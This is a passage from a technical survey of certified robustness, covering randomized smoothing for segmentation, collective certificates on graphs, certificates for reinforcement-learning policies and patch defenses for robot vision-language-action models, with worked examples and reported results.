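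The difference is enormous in an image with 6.3 million color values. A random perturbation points almost entirely in harmless directions, and its component along any one direction, including the most damaging one, is typically about 1/2,500 of its length. The paper's results fit this explanation. When the radius grows almost fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.82, the share of uncertified pixels rises only from 0.064% to 0.076%.

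At σ = 0.25, the smoothing methods also add noise with a length of about 630 to a Cityscapes image, while the certified perturbation has a length of 0.17. This noise causes most abstentions, so the 7% for SegCertify does not estimate how many pixels an attacker could change in the original network.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest a version of conformal inference that allows for changes in the distribution of perturbations. It would cover distributions close to the assumed uniform one, but an attacker who always submits the single worst image does not produce such a distribution.

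## How many predictions one perturbation can change

SegCertify certifies each pixel against the worst attack on that pixel and then counts the certified pixels. But an attacker has to use one perturbation for the whole image, and the perturbation that changes one pixel's label may not change another's. The count can therefore understate how many pixels would keep their labels under attack.

Suppose that making a detector miss a pedestrian in a street scene takes a perturbation of size 0.3 in the left half of the image, and making it miss a cyclist takes one of size 0.3 in the right half. At input radius 0.35, neither detection can be certified on its own. But removing both takes a perturbation of size √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so at least one always survives. A collective certificate gives a lower bound on the number of predictions that survive any single perturbation, but does not identify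 which ones survive.

### The attacker's problem

Let g₁, …, g_N be the smoothed model's predictions for one input x. The attacker picks a single x′ within distance ε of x so that as few predictions as possible keep their labels. The number that survive is

min over x′ of Σ 1[gₙ(x′) = gₙ(x)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum can run over all the predictions or only some, such as the correctly labeled pixels.

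Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, bound it in two steps. Let Hₙ be the set of inputs at which the certificate for prediction n guarantees its original label. Then

min Σ 1[gₙ(x′) = gₙ(x)] ≥ min Σ 1[x′ ∈ Hₙ] ≥ Σ min 1[x′ ∈ Hₙ].

The middle expression, which a collective certificate uses, counts a prediction as lost whenever x′ lies outside its certificate, even if the label would stay the same. The last expression also lets the attacker choose a different x′ for each prediction, which gives the separate count.

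With ordinary smoothing, the two counts are equal. Each Hₙ is a ball around x with radius rₙ, and any x′ at distance ε, in any direction, lies outside every ball with a radius below ε. If three pixels have radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, any perturbation of size 0.5 moves x outside the first two balls, so both counts certify one pixel. A ball-shaped certificate contains no information about where in the image a prediction is vulnerable. To do better, the certificates must distinguish between parts of the input.

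### Predictions with separate receptive fields

In a strictly local model, each prediction depends on only a limited part of the input. For example, a graph neural network can predict the topic of each paper in a citation network, where the papers are nodes and their words are the nodes' attributes. It labels each node using the attributes of that node and its neighbors. In a two-layer model, a node's label depends only on nodes at most two links away, which form its receptive field.

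Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, built the first collective certificate on this property, and had presented it at a conference in 2021, before the work on localized smoothing. In the simplest version, the attacker may change up to r attributes anywhere in the graph. Let pₙ be the smallest number of changes against which node n has no certificate. Changes outside its receptive field cannot affect its label, so only those inside count. If the attacker makes bₘ changes at node m, then

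- the total Σ bₘ is at most r;
- node n counts as lost only if the changes in its receptive field add up to at least pₙ.

Computing the collective certificate means finding the allocation of the attacker's changes that could alter the most nodes' predictions. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose ten nodes have receptive fields that don't overlap, and each node takes seven changes to attack. With a budget of 20 changes, the attacker could alter any one node's prediction, so certifying each node separately guarantees none of them. But the attacker could alter only two predictions at once, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least eight stay the same.

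The individual certificates can come from smoothing, which here flips attributes and links at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Schuchardt and colleagues proved that, for certificates obtained this way, no better collective certificate can be derived from the label probabilities and receptive fields alone.

Solving the program exactly took up to 94 hours, so they relaxed it by letting nodes be partly lost and attributes partly changed. The relaxation gives the attacker more options, which can lower the certified count but never make it invalid. The relaxed result was at most 4.3% lower than the exact one at budgets of 12 changes or fewer, where they could solve both versions.

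The next table shows the average certified budget, which is the mean of all budgets weighted by the share of nodes certified at each. In the first three rows, the certificates come from smoothing and the attacker can delete attributes. In the last row, they come from analyzing the network's weights and the attacker can add attributes.

| Graph | Nodes | Separate count | Collective certificate | Seconds per certificate |
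|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 7.2 | 351.7 | 0.3 |
| Reuters | 862 | 6.5 | 265.6 | 0.1 |
| WebKB | 877 | 8.1 | 309.3 | 0.1 |
| Citeseer, additions | 2,110 | 17.1 | 971.4 | 0.4 |

These gains are less dramatic than they look. An average of 352 means that some nodes are still safe when the attacker can make hundreds of deletions, not that a typical node withstands 352. The measure also gives a lot of weight to large budgets at which few nodes are still safe. A method that certified just 1% of the nodes at every budget up to 1,000 would score 500.

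The budget at which half of the nodes are still certified is easier to interpret. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, this budget was 39 attribute deletions with the collective certificate and 6 with the separate count. With 21 deletions, the collective certificate covered 77% of the nodes for a standard graph network and 88% for one designed to resist outliers among a node's neighbors.

When the attacker can add links, the method gives the same result as the separate count. A new link can bring any node into any other node's receptive field, so every prediction potentially depends on the whole graph.

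### Different noise for different predictions

Most segmentation networks aren't strictly local either. A pixel's label may depend on the whole image, although nearby pixels usually matter most. Schuchardt and colleagues call such models softly local. Their method, localized smoothing, makes use of this by adding less noise to the parts of the input that matter most for a prediction:

1. Divide the image into a grid.
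2. For each cell, make noisy copies of the whole image, with little noise in that cell and more noise further away.
3. Run the network on these copies, but keep only the labels inside the cell and take the majority vote for each pixel.
4. Join the cells into a complete label map.

In one setting with three rows and five columns, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 in the cell being labeled, 0.32 in the adjacent cells and 0.83 four columns away.

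To get the certificate, divide each coordinate by the standard deviation σ_d of its own noise. All the noise then has standard deviation 1, and the usual certificate applies to the rescaled perturbation. If a pixel's label has probability pₙ above one half, it survives every perturbation δ with

Σ δ_d²/σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(pₙ))².

This region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions with more noise. The weight 1/σ_d² measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in coordinate d.

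The attacker again has a budget to divide. Let b_d = δ_d² be the amount spent on coordinate d, so that the total is at most ε². Write w for the weights of prediction n and ηₙ for its threshold, the right-hand side above. The certificate is the smallest possible value of Σ tₙ, where each tₙ is 0 or 1 and

Σ w_d b_d ≥ (1 − tₙ)ηₙ for every prediction n.

Setting tₙ to 0 means the prediction is lost. This constraint allows that only if the attacker has perturbed the input enough in the places where that prediction is sensitive.

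### Two predictions, one budget

Suppose an image has two regions, with one prediction in each. The first prediction has weights (1, 0.1), the second has weights (0.1, 1), and both thresholds are 1. These values correspond to noise of standard deviation 1 in a prediction's own region and 3.2 in the other, with each label receiving 84% of the votes.

The attacker can change either prediction by spending a budget of 1 on its own region. To change both, the amounts b₁ and b₂ must satisfy

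b₁ + 0.1b₂ ≥ 1 and 0.1b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 1.1(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 2, so the budget must be at least 1.82, and allocating 0.91 to each region is enough. For budgets from 1 up to 1.82, the separate count certifies neither prediction, while the collective certificate guarantees one. Since the budget is a squared distance, this range corresponds to input radii from 1 to 1.35.

The gain depends on how sensitive each prediction is to the other's region:

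| Weight of the other region | Budget to change either prediction | Budget to change both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a weight of 1, the noise is the same everywhere and the certified regions are round, so there is no gain. A weight of 0 gives strict locality, which localized smoothing achieves by adding enough noise outside the receptive field to hide everything there. Schuchardt and colleagues show that their earlier graph certificate is a special case of this.

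### Making the program small enough to solve

A Cityscapes image at half its width and height has about 520,000 pixels and 1.6 million color values. The program would have 2.1 million variables, one for each pixel and each color value. Each pixel would also need its own set of noisy images.

Grouping solves both problems. All the pixels in a grid cell share the same noisy copies and therefore the same weights. The noise level is constant within each cell, so how the attacker distributes the perturbation inside a cell makes no difference, and one variable per cell is enough. The method also rounds the thresholds down to a limited number of values, so that pixels in the same cell with the same rounded threshold can share a variable. This makes the certificate slightly weaker but keeps it valid. With 24 cells and 2,048 threshold values, about 49,000 variables remain.

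The experiments also used a linear relaxation, in which tₙ can take any value between 0 and 1. With a budget of 1.5 in the two-region example, the relaxed program certifies 0.35 predictions, which can be rounded up to 1 because the true count is a whole number. Before solving the program, the method sets aside every prediction that would survive even if the attacker spent the whole budget on its most sensitive coordinate, because the relaxation might otherwise count it as partly lost.

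### Results on images

Schuchardt and colleagues compared localized smoothing with a version of SegCertify modified to give each pixel its own radius, using 100 half-size images from Pascal VOC. The average certified radius here is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against input radius, so a pixel with the wrong label adds nothing. This differs from the definition used for graphs.

The first experiment used a network made strictly local by cutting each image into four parts and labeling each part with the others blacked out. Localized smoothing gave this network the same IoU as SegCertify and a larger average radius. Both did better than center smoothing with the number of changed labels as its distance.

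The main test used U-Net, an ordinary segmentation network, with a grid of 15 cells. When both methods used 10,240 samples for each pixel, localized smoothing gave the better trade-off between mean IoU and average radius for all models with a mean IoU above 35%. For example, SegCertify with σ = 0.1 had a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing reached 52.4% and 0.25.

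This result depends on the linear program. In one setting, the collective certificate extended to a radius of 1.15, while counting the localized certificates separately certified nothing beyond 0.45, because an attacker can concentrate on one cell and face only the low noise there.

But each of the 15 cells needs its own noisy images, so localized smoothing had to run the network 15 times as often. With the same total of 153,600 runs, SegCertify did better over most of the range. Localized smoothing remained better only for models with a mean IoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%.

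The number of samples limits the radius, which explains part of this reversal. With about 41,500 pixels to certify and a failure probability of 0.01, a pixel whose label never changes gets a radius of at most about 3.0σ from 10,240 samples and 3.7σ from 153,600. SegCertify's largest possible radius therefore grows by about a quarter when it can use every sample for every pixel.

Localized smoothing was of little use on Cityscapes. Schuchardt and colleagues used DeepLabv3, a network designed to use a wide area around each pixel, and a grid of 24 cells. With equal total sampling, localized smoothing gave stronger certificates only for models with a mean IoU below 0.11. Giving it 24 times as many samples raised this limit to 0.21, but models at that level are still too inaccurate for most purposes. The network was trained on uniform noise instead of the localized noise used for certification,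 so the test doesn't show whether the architecture or the training caused the weak results.

Sampling takes almost all of the computing time. For each Cityscapes image, 153,600 runs took 20 minutes and each linear program took less than three seconds. At that speed, the version with 24 times as many samples would need about eight hours per image. U-Net took 70 seconds per image on the smaller Pascal VOC photographs.

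A grid with only one cell gives the same guarantees as SegCertify. With more cells, the method needs predictions that rely on different parts of the input. If each label depends equally on the whole image, heavy noise far from a pixel harms its prediction as much as heavy noise nearby, and accuracy falls.

The gain also depends on which predictions the user counts. An attacker must divide the budget to change labels across a whole street scene, but a single pedestrian's pixels are close together and their predictions mostly depend on the same area, so one perturbation there could change them all. A collective certificate may therefore guarantee that most of the image keeps its labels without guaranteeing the pedestrian's labels.

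### Results on graphs

Localized smoothing worked better on graphs. The main test used the Citeseer graph and APPNP, a neural network that combines predictions from the whole graph but gives more weight to closely connected nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues divided the graph into five clusters and deleted attributes more often in clusters with few links to the one being labeled. Both methods used 500,000 samples in total, so localized smoothing had only 100,000 for each cluster.

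Localized smoothing achieved average certified radii against attribute deletions up to three times as large as those with uniform noise. Its most accurate model was about seven percentage points more accurate than the best model with uniform noise. Sampling took 17 minutes, and each linear program took 11 seconds.

Part of the gain in radius comes from a faster certificate rather than from locality. Schuchardt and colleagues devised it because the older certificate for random attribute flips becomes too slow when there are many different flip probabilities. The new one averages the network's class scores and uses their variance to bound how far the average can fall, much as Zhang and Frank do for regression. It beat the older certificate against deletions even with uniform noise. When both methods used the new certificate, localized smoothing still had clearly larger radii and the same advantage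 in accuracy.

Other tests gave mixed results. On Cora-ML, localized smoothing raised the average radius against deletions by 20% but lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. On Citeseer with a six-layer network, localized smoothing did better against deletions, but uniform noise gave some larger radii against additions. The new variance-based certificate is weak against additions when the noise rarely adds attributes, but adding them more often would fill the sparse attribute lists with random words.

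### Later collective certificates

The graph certificate from 2021 cannot handle an attacker who adds links. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) handles one kind of attacker who does, by inserting a limited number of new nodes, each with any attributes and a limited number of links. The smoothing deletes nodes and links at random, so a message from an inserted node reaches its target only if every node and link along the way survives.

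Lai and colleagues assume that any message a node receives from an inserted node changes the base model's prediction. A node's label is then safe if the chance of receiving such a message is less than half the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely labels. Suppose the smoothing keeps each node and each link with probability 0.3. A direct link from an inserted node is then active 9% of the time. If a node's top label leads by 0.6, the attacker needs at least four such links to threaten it, because three deliver a message 25% of the time, which is below the 30% limit.

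Suppose the attacker inserts 100 nodes with six links each into a graph of 2,000 such nodes. With 600 links, the attacker could threaten any single node, so certifying each node separately certifies none. But in a one-layer network, the attacker can threaten at most 150 nodes at once, so at least 92.5% keep their labels. More layers add indirect paths, which makes the problem of allocating links quadratic, but Lai and colleagues relax it to a linear program.

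When the inserted nodes made up 5% of the graph's size, the certified share on Citeseer rose from 0% to 81.2%, and solving the program took about a minute. The share on Cora-ML also exceeded 80%. These figures apply only to attacks that insert nodes, not to attacks that add links between existing nodes.

The same reasoning applies when the attacker tampers with training data, because all later predictions depend on the same corrupted dataset. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses a mixed-integer program to bound how many predicted node labels a single set of falsified training labels can change. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) assumes the attacker can poison a fixed number of the examples used to adapt a model, and bounds how many test inputs any one choice of poisoned examples can cause the model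 to misclassify. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers models that train on separate parts of the data and then vote, and extends this method to text by treating the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) as a classification.

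## Certifying the action a policy takes at one step

The models covered so far handle each input separately, but a policy's actions affect its later inputs. The simplest certificate for a policy ignores this effect and covers a single step. It guarantees that the policy takes the same action on every slightly perturbed version of its current input.

### States, observations and action values

At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong. The policy receives an observation of that state, here the screen image, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. In an observation attack, the attacker changes the image but not the underlying state, so the policy reacts as if the ball were somewhere else. The attack can affect the game only through the policy's action, so a perturbation that leaves the action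 unchanged has no effect.

Many policies choose their actions by estimated value. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the best available actions afterwards. In Q-learning, a network learns these values by making its estimates satisfy

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × (expected highest Q-value in the next state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy then takes the action with the highest value.

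A policy that chooses among a few actions is a classifier whose labels are actions. We can smooth it by taking a vote over copies of the observation with Gaussian noise added. If the policy chooses the winning action with probability p under this noise, that action has the usual certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). The attacker may have watched the whole episode so far, but must choose this step's perturbation before the policy draws this step's noise, so the classifier proof applies unchanged.

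### Averaging the action values

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) average each action's Q-values over the noise instead of counting votes, and their smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. The two rules can choose different actions. Suppose braking has a Q-value of 5 in every noisy copy of the observation, while driving on has a Q-value of 6 in 60% of them and 0 in the rest. Driving on wins the vote, but its average is 3.6, so the averaging policy brakes.

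Let q₁ and q₂ be the positions of the best and second-best averages within the range of possible values, from 0 to 1. By the range-based bound for averages, a perturbation of size ε can lower Φ⁻¹(q₁) by at most ε/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(q₂) by as much, so the best action stays ahead up to the radius

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

The range of Q-values is not known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate one from sampled play and clip every value to it. Clipping keeps the certificate valid even if the estimate is poor. The averages are also estimated from a sample, so the method lowers q₁ and raises q₂ by a Hoeffding correction. Their experiments use 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, which makes each correction 1.2% of the range.

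Suppose values range from 0 to 10, the best action averages 6 and the runner-up averages 5. Then q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, and the radius is 0.127σ, or 0.096σ after the correction. The next table shows how the radius depends on the gap between the two averages.

| Best average | Runner-up | Radius, exact averages | Radius, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.03σ | none |
| 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.13σ | 0.10σ |
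| 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.64σ | 0.59σ |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.64σ | 1.54σ |

The first row is common in games, because the agent can often correct a poor move at the next step, which leaves the values of different actions close together. An action gets no certificate unless it leads by at least 2.4% of the range. However large the lead, the sample size caps the radius at 2.25σ.

As with box coordinates, the range-based bound does not account for how little the values vary between noisy copies. If the best action were worth exactly 6 and the runner-up exactly 5 in every copy, the best action would win every vote, and the voting certificate would have a radius of 3.43σ for the same sample. A user who prefers averages could get much closer to that radius by bounding the difference between the two values and using its whole distribution. Since the difference is 1 in every copy and can never fall below −10, this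 method gives a radius of about 2.1σ.

A policy has to act at every step, so the deployed policy never abstains and takes the action with the highest sampled average even when it cannot certify that action. Close to the certified radius, an attack can bring the top two averages so close together that sampling error determines which is higher, and the policy may then take the wrong action. A classifier would usually abstain here. Each of the two bounds may fail with probability 5%, so up to 10% of the certificates in an episode could be false, although Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and the true share is probably much smaller.

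### Certified radii in Atari games

Wu and colleagues tested agents on two Atari games, Freeway and Pong, in episodes of 500 steps. They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1. The training methods included ordinary Q-learning, training with Gaussian noise, training on attacked images, SA-MDP and RadialRL. SA-MDP comes in two versions and adds a penalty when the preferred action changes under small perturbations. RadialRL minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attack.

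In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, both versions of SA-MDP reached certified radii above 2.0 at σ = 4.0, and RadialRL reached 1.6 at σ = 1.0. A radius of 2.0 covers an attacker who changes four pixel values across the full brightness scale. The agents trained normally or with Gaussian noise did best at a σ of about 0.1, where the cap limits the radius to 0.23.

These large radii should be interpreted with care. For RadialRL to reach 1.6σ, the best action's average value must exceed the runner-up's by at least 84% of the value range, a far larger gap than the choice of action at one step normally makes. Heavy noise probably pushes many of the network's outputs past the limits of that range, so clipping puts one action near the top and the other near the bottom. Noise of σ = 4.0 is also four times the full brightness scale, yet the scores of the SA-MDP and RadialRL agents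 did not fall. An agent can collect points in Freeway by moving up almost all the time, so these agents may hardly depend on the image, and a policy that ignored the image entirely would have an unlimited radius.

Pong needs much more precise play. Most agents could tolerate only noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.03, which caps the certified radius at 0.07, enough to change a single pixel value by 17 of the 255 brightness levels. SA-MDP again had the largest radii, in the version that computes its penalty with a convex relaxation.

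In Pong, the radius is small while the ball flies toward the opponent, grows after the opponent returns it, rises steeply as the ball nears the agent's paddle, and drops sharply once the point is over. This follows from the formula, because the gap between action values is widest when the choice of action matters most. An attacker can most easily change the actions that make little difference, so the share of certified steps can make a policy look more vulnerable than it is.

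Two smaller environments gave a different ranking. In CartPole, where the input is only four numbers, even the ordinary agent tolerated noise well. CARRL, which takes the action with the best guaranteed value under perturbation, outperformed the other agents as σ grew. In a highway-driving simulator, CARRL did best at small σ, while one version of SA-MDP kept its actions stable over a wide range of noise levels. CARRL was not an option for the Atari games because its bounds are practical only for low-dimensional inputs.

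Smoothing one observation with 10,000 copies took between two and nine seconds on a graphics card. That is fast enough for testing a policy but too slow for playing a game or driving a vehicle in real time.

### Discarding impossible observations

Gaussian noise often produces observations that could never occur, such as two cars in the same place. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual radius can be wrong if a filter discards these noisy copies and the policy votes only on the rest. If the filter discards nine copies in ten and one action wins 90% of the remaining votes, that action has the support of only 9% of all the copies. The shift bound applies to the 9% but not to the 90%, because moving the observation also changes how many copies pass the filter.

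One of their examples has a single input number and σ = 1. The filter keeps a copy only if it is below −1, where the model gives one label, or above 1, where it gives the other. At input −0.1, the first label wins 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the two labels tie at input 0, so the answer changes after a move of just over 0.1.

Khilji and colleagues fix this without extra runs by counting the discarded copies in the total, which leaves 18.4% for the first label and 13.6% for the second. Half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.184) and Φ⁻¹(0.136) is 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary. The ordinary formula also remains valid if the permitted observations form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted observations is also permitted. Fixed limits on each sensor reading give a convex set, but a ban on overlapping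 cars does not, because the average of "car A is left of car B" and "car A is right of car B" puts the cars in the same place. Clipping readings to their limits also keeps the formula valid, because the clipping is part of the base model.

### Training for a larger radius

Training on noisy observations helps a policy handle noise but does not directly increase its certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains policies directly for a larger radius at individual steps, with the eventual goal of a guarantee on the expected return.

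The obstacle is that a program finds the radius for the return by binary search, and training needs a formula with a gradient. They first derive a simpler radius that depends on the lowest return r in a sample of noisy episodes. If P is a lower confidence limit on the probability of a return of at least r, the expected return stays above a target ξ for every attack of total size up to

σ (Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r)).

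For example, if 10,000 noisy episodes all return at least 100, then P is 0.986 at α = 0.05, and the expected return is certified to stay at or above 80 for perturbations up to 1.37σ. This formula still has no usable gradient, because P comes from counting episodes. Wang and colleagues reason that the certified return falls because errors at single steps accumulate, so they train the network to increase the radii for individual actions instead of the radius for the episode.

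The extra objective interferes with Q-learning because it can inflate the estimated values and stop training from converging. To avoid this, the method uses two networks. A reference network learns the action values as usual, and the policy network learns to choose the same actions while increasing its radii.

The reported certified expected returns are up to twice those of earlier training methods. That doubling is the best result among the tasks tested, and it measures the guaranteed return, so it does not show that the certified radius of a typical action doubled.

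### When smoothing costs too much

A large radius is useful only if the smoothed policy still performs its task. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies four agents that must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window around itself, and all four use the same network. One wrong move can block a neighbor and leave the whole team stuck.

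Ahmed trained the base policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then added training on attacked observations and, in some versions, a loss that rewards a larger certified radius. The success rates below are the share of agents that reach their goals when the policies are not smoothed. The radii are for the same policies smoothed with σ = 0.10.

| Training | Success, no attack | Success, worst attack | Average certified radius |
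|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| With attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With attacks and radius loss | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| PPO, radius loss added afterwards | 59.2% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| With attacks, radius loss added afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Smoothing any of these policies reduced its success rate without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed deployed them without smoothing and used the radii only to compare training methods. He does not explain why the noise does so much harm, though it is light for inputs that are all 0 or 1. The certificate does not cover the deployed policies, so their resistance to attack has only been shown experimentally.

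The policy with the largest radius did worst under attack. With 500 samples and α = 0.001, no radius can exceed 0.22, so an average of 0.207 means that at most states the policy chose the same action for almost all noisy copies. An agent that always waited would be just as stable but would never reach its goal. Ahmed attributes the failure to training these last two policies to copy a teacher's decisions along the teacher's own paths. Once deployed, they reached states that the teacher's examples did not cover. Applying the radius loss to the states that the policy itself visits avoided this problem.

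That version raised success under the worst attack from 59.2% to 77.5%, although the average certified radius hardly changed. The radii are also too small to explain its resistance. The attack that reduced PPO to 2.5% success changes each of the 75 inputs by up to 0.2, so its l2 size can reach 1.7, about 12 times the average certified radius. A stronger attack may exist, because this one takes only a single step. A ten-step search with five random starts left PPO with 72.5% success at the same attack size, but it was probably poorly tuned, since a longer search should do at least as much damage as a single step.

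Each certificate covers one agent at one step. To certify that the whole team acts as it would without an attack, all four agents need a sufficient radius at that step. An episode of 64 steps involves 256 certificates, and with α = 0.001 for each, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 26%.

### What a bound on a continuous action means

For continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor commands, the certificate bounds how much an attack can change the action. Suppose a policy with median smoothing sets a vehicle's heading, and its noisy outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree. An attack of size ε = σ can change the heading by at most 1 degree.

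Whether a 1-degree error is safe depends on how long it lasts. At 20 meters per second, the error moves the vehicle 3.5 centimeters sideways in a tenth of a second. If the attacker pushes in the same direction at every step, the vehicle is 70 centimeters off course after two seconds unless the policy corrects for the drift. The bound does not rule this out, because it only limits how far each action can be from the one the policy would have taken without the attack from the vehicle's current position.

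When an action has several coordinates, a robot may be safe at the center of the certified box but not at every corner.

### Robots and visible patches

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. An attacker can disrupt them with a printed patch or an object with a misleading surface pattern. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies actions against such attacks without adding Gaussian noise.

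Their attacker may change the pixels in one region of limited size in any way, but no pixels outside it. The defense uses a set of masks, each of which blanks out part of the image, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any permitted patch. It works as follows:

1. Apply one mask and compute the action.
2. Add each of the masks in turn as a second mask, and compute the action again.
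3. If all these actions are close enough to the first, execute the first and mark it as certified.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask. If none passes, execute the best candidate without a certificate.

One of the second masks must hide the patch, wherever it is. The action computed with that mask cannot depend on the patch, so it is the same action the policy would compute on a clean image with the same two areas hidden. The executed action is close to this one.

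Two actions count as "close enough" if the distance between them is within a tolerance measured on episodes without an attack. Each pair of masks has its own scale, because hiding the object to be grasped changes the action more than hiding the background. The distance is an average over all the action's coordinates, so with seven coordinates, an average deviation of 5% allows one to deviate by 35% if the other six don't change.

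This guarantee and an l2 guarantee cover very different attacks. Completely changing a color patch 38 pixels wide, one of the sizes Lu and colleagues tested, can require an l2 perturbation of size 66 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The largest l2 radii certified in Freeway were around 2. An l2 certificate covers a faint change to the whole image, but the masks offer no protection against one.

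An l2 certificate for a clean observation covers in advance every attack within the radius. The masking test instead runs on the image the robot receives and shows whether the action on that image is protected. An attacker can make the test fail, in which case the robot continues without a certificate.

The main experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. The table gives average results over four groups of tasks. A success counts as certified only if every action in the episode passed the test.

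| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The proof behind a certified success covers only the closeness of the actions, not whether the robot would have succeeded under every permitted attack. It extends to the task only if every episode made up of such actions succeeds, which nobody can check for all possible episodes.

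A looser tolerance certifies more episodes but guarantees less about each action. Lu and colleagues set theirs so that up to half of the episodes without an attack may fail the test, which means only about half of the episodes similar to those used for calibration should pass. Most of the certified rates are well above half, so the test episodes were apparently easier to certify than the calibration episodes.

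On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. The defense raised the number completed with a patch to six, of which three were certified. A difference of two trials is too small to show how much the defense helps outside simulation. The test can also be slow, because with 64 masks it runs the model at least 65 times per decision, and more than 4,000 times if no first mask passes and the comparisons do not stop early.

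### Why stable steps do not bound the reward

Certificates for single steps protect the reward of a whole episode in the special case where the environment is deterministic and every action in the episode has a certified radius above ε. No attack of size ε can then change any of the actions, so the agent collects the same reward. In a random environment, this guarantee covers only the sequence of events the agent encountered. In another run, the traffic may be different and lead to observations with smaller radii.

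Even in a deterministic game, certificates for single steps don't guarantee the episode's reward if one step is uncertified. A changed action at that step can take the agent to a state that the original episode never reached, and the radii along the original path don't show how the policy behaves there. The agent may lose no reward or lose the whole game. To bound the reward from single steps, CROP has to follow every path that an attack could cause the agent to take.

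## Certifying the total reward of an episode

The return, which is the total reward over an episode, is harder to certify than a single action because an attacker affects it through a long chain of states, observations and actions. However, a guarantee on the return can still hold even if the attack changes some actions, as long as the agent collects enough reward.

One way to get such a guarantee is to treat the whole episode as a single random event, such as "the agent wins", and bound how far an attack can lower its probability. Another is to follow every sequence of actions that an attacker could force.

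### An attacker who reacts to earlier noise

Suppose the policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation. If the attacker had to choose all the perturbations before the episode began, certifying the episode would be no harder than certifying a classifier with a very long input. For example, 200 observations of four numbers each would form a single input of 800 numbers, and the shift bound would apply to it directly.

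An adaptive adversary can choose each perturbation after seeing the agent's earlier actions, which can reveal the noise the agent drew. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode in which the true observations are fixed. In a simple version, the attacker does nothing at the first step, then adds 1 to the second observation if the first step's noise was positive and subtracts 1 if it was negative.

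Every episode contains a perturbation of size 1, but the average of the noisy observations is the same as without an attack because the attack moves half of the noise distribution up and the other half down. No fixed perturbation could do this, so the classifier proof, which compares a Gaussian with a shifted copy of itself, does not apply.

### One budget for the whole episode

In *Policy Smoothing*, the policy acts on a single noisy copy of each observation. It takes no votes, so smoothing adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The attacker may perturb every observation, subject to a budget B for the episode:

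√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where εₜ is the perturbation at step t. They can spend the budget evenly or save it for the moments that matter most. Each perturbation may depend on all the states, observations and actions so far.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if an event has probability p without an attack, its probability under any such attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the shift bound with the episode budget in place of the input radius. A policy that wins 90% of its noisy episodes still wins at least 61% when the perturbation budget is B = σ. Spread evenly over 200 steps, that budget allows a perturbation of about 0.07σ per step. On a game image of 84 × 84 pixels, the noise at each step has a typical length of 84σ, about 1,200 times as long as the perturbation.

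The theorem does not require the agent to see the full state, and the environment may be random.

### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma is a classical result in statistics about telling two probability distributions apart. In smoothing, it identifies the event that loses the most probability under an attack. This event is built by adding outcomes in order, starting with those whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor, until their total probability without the attack is p.

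With an adaptive attacker, this worst event could have a very complicated shape. The proof avoids having to describe it:

1. Replace an attacker who makes random choices with one who doesn't. Some sequence of choices must do at least as much damage as the average, so this loses nothing.
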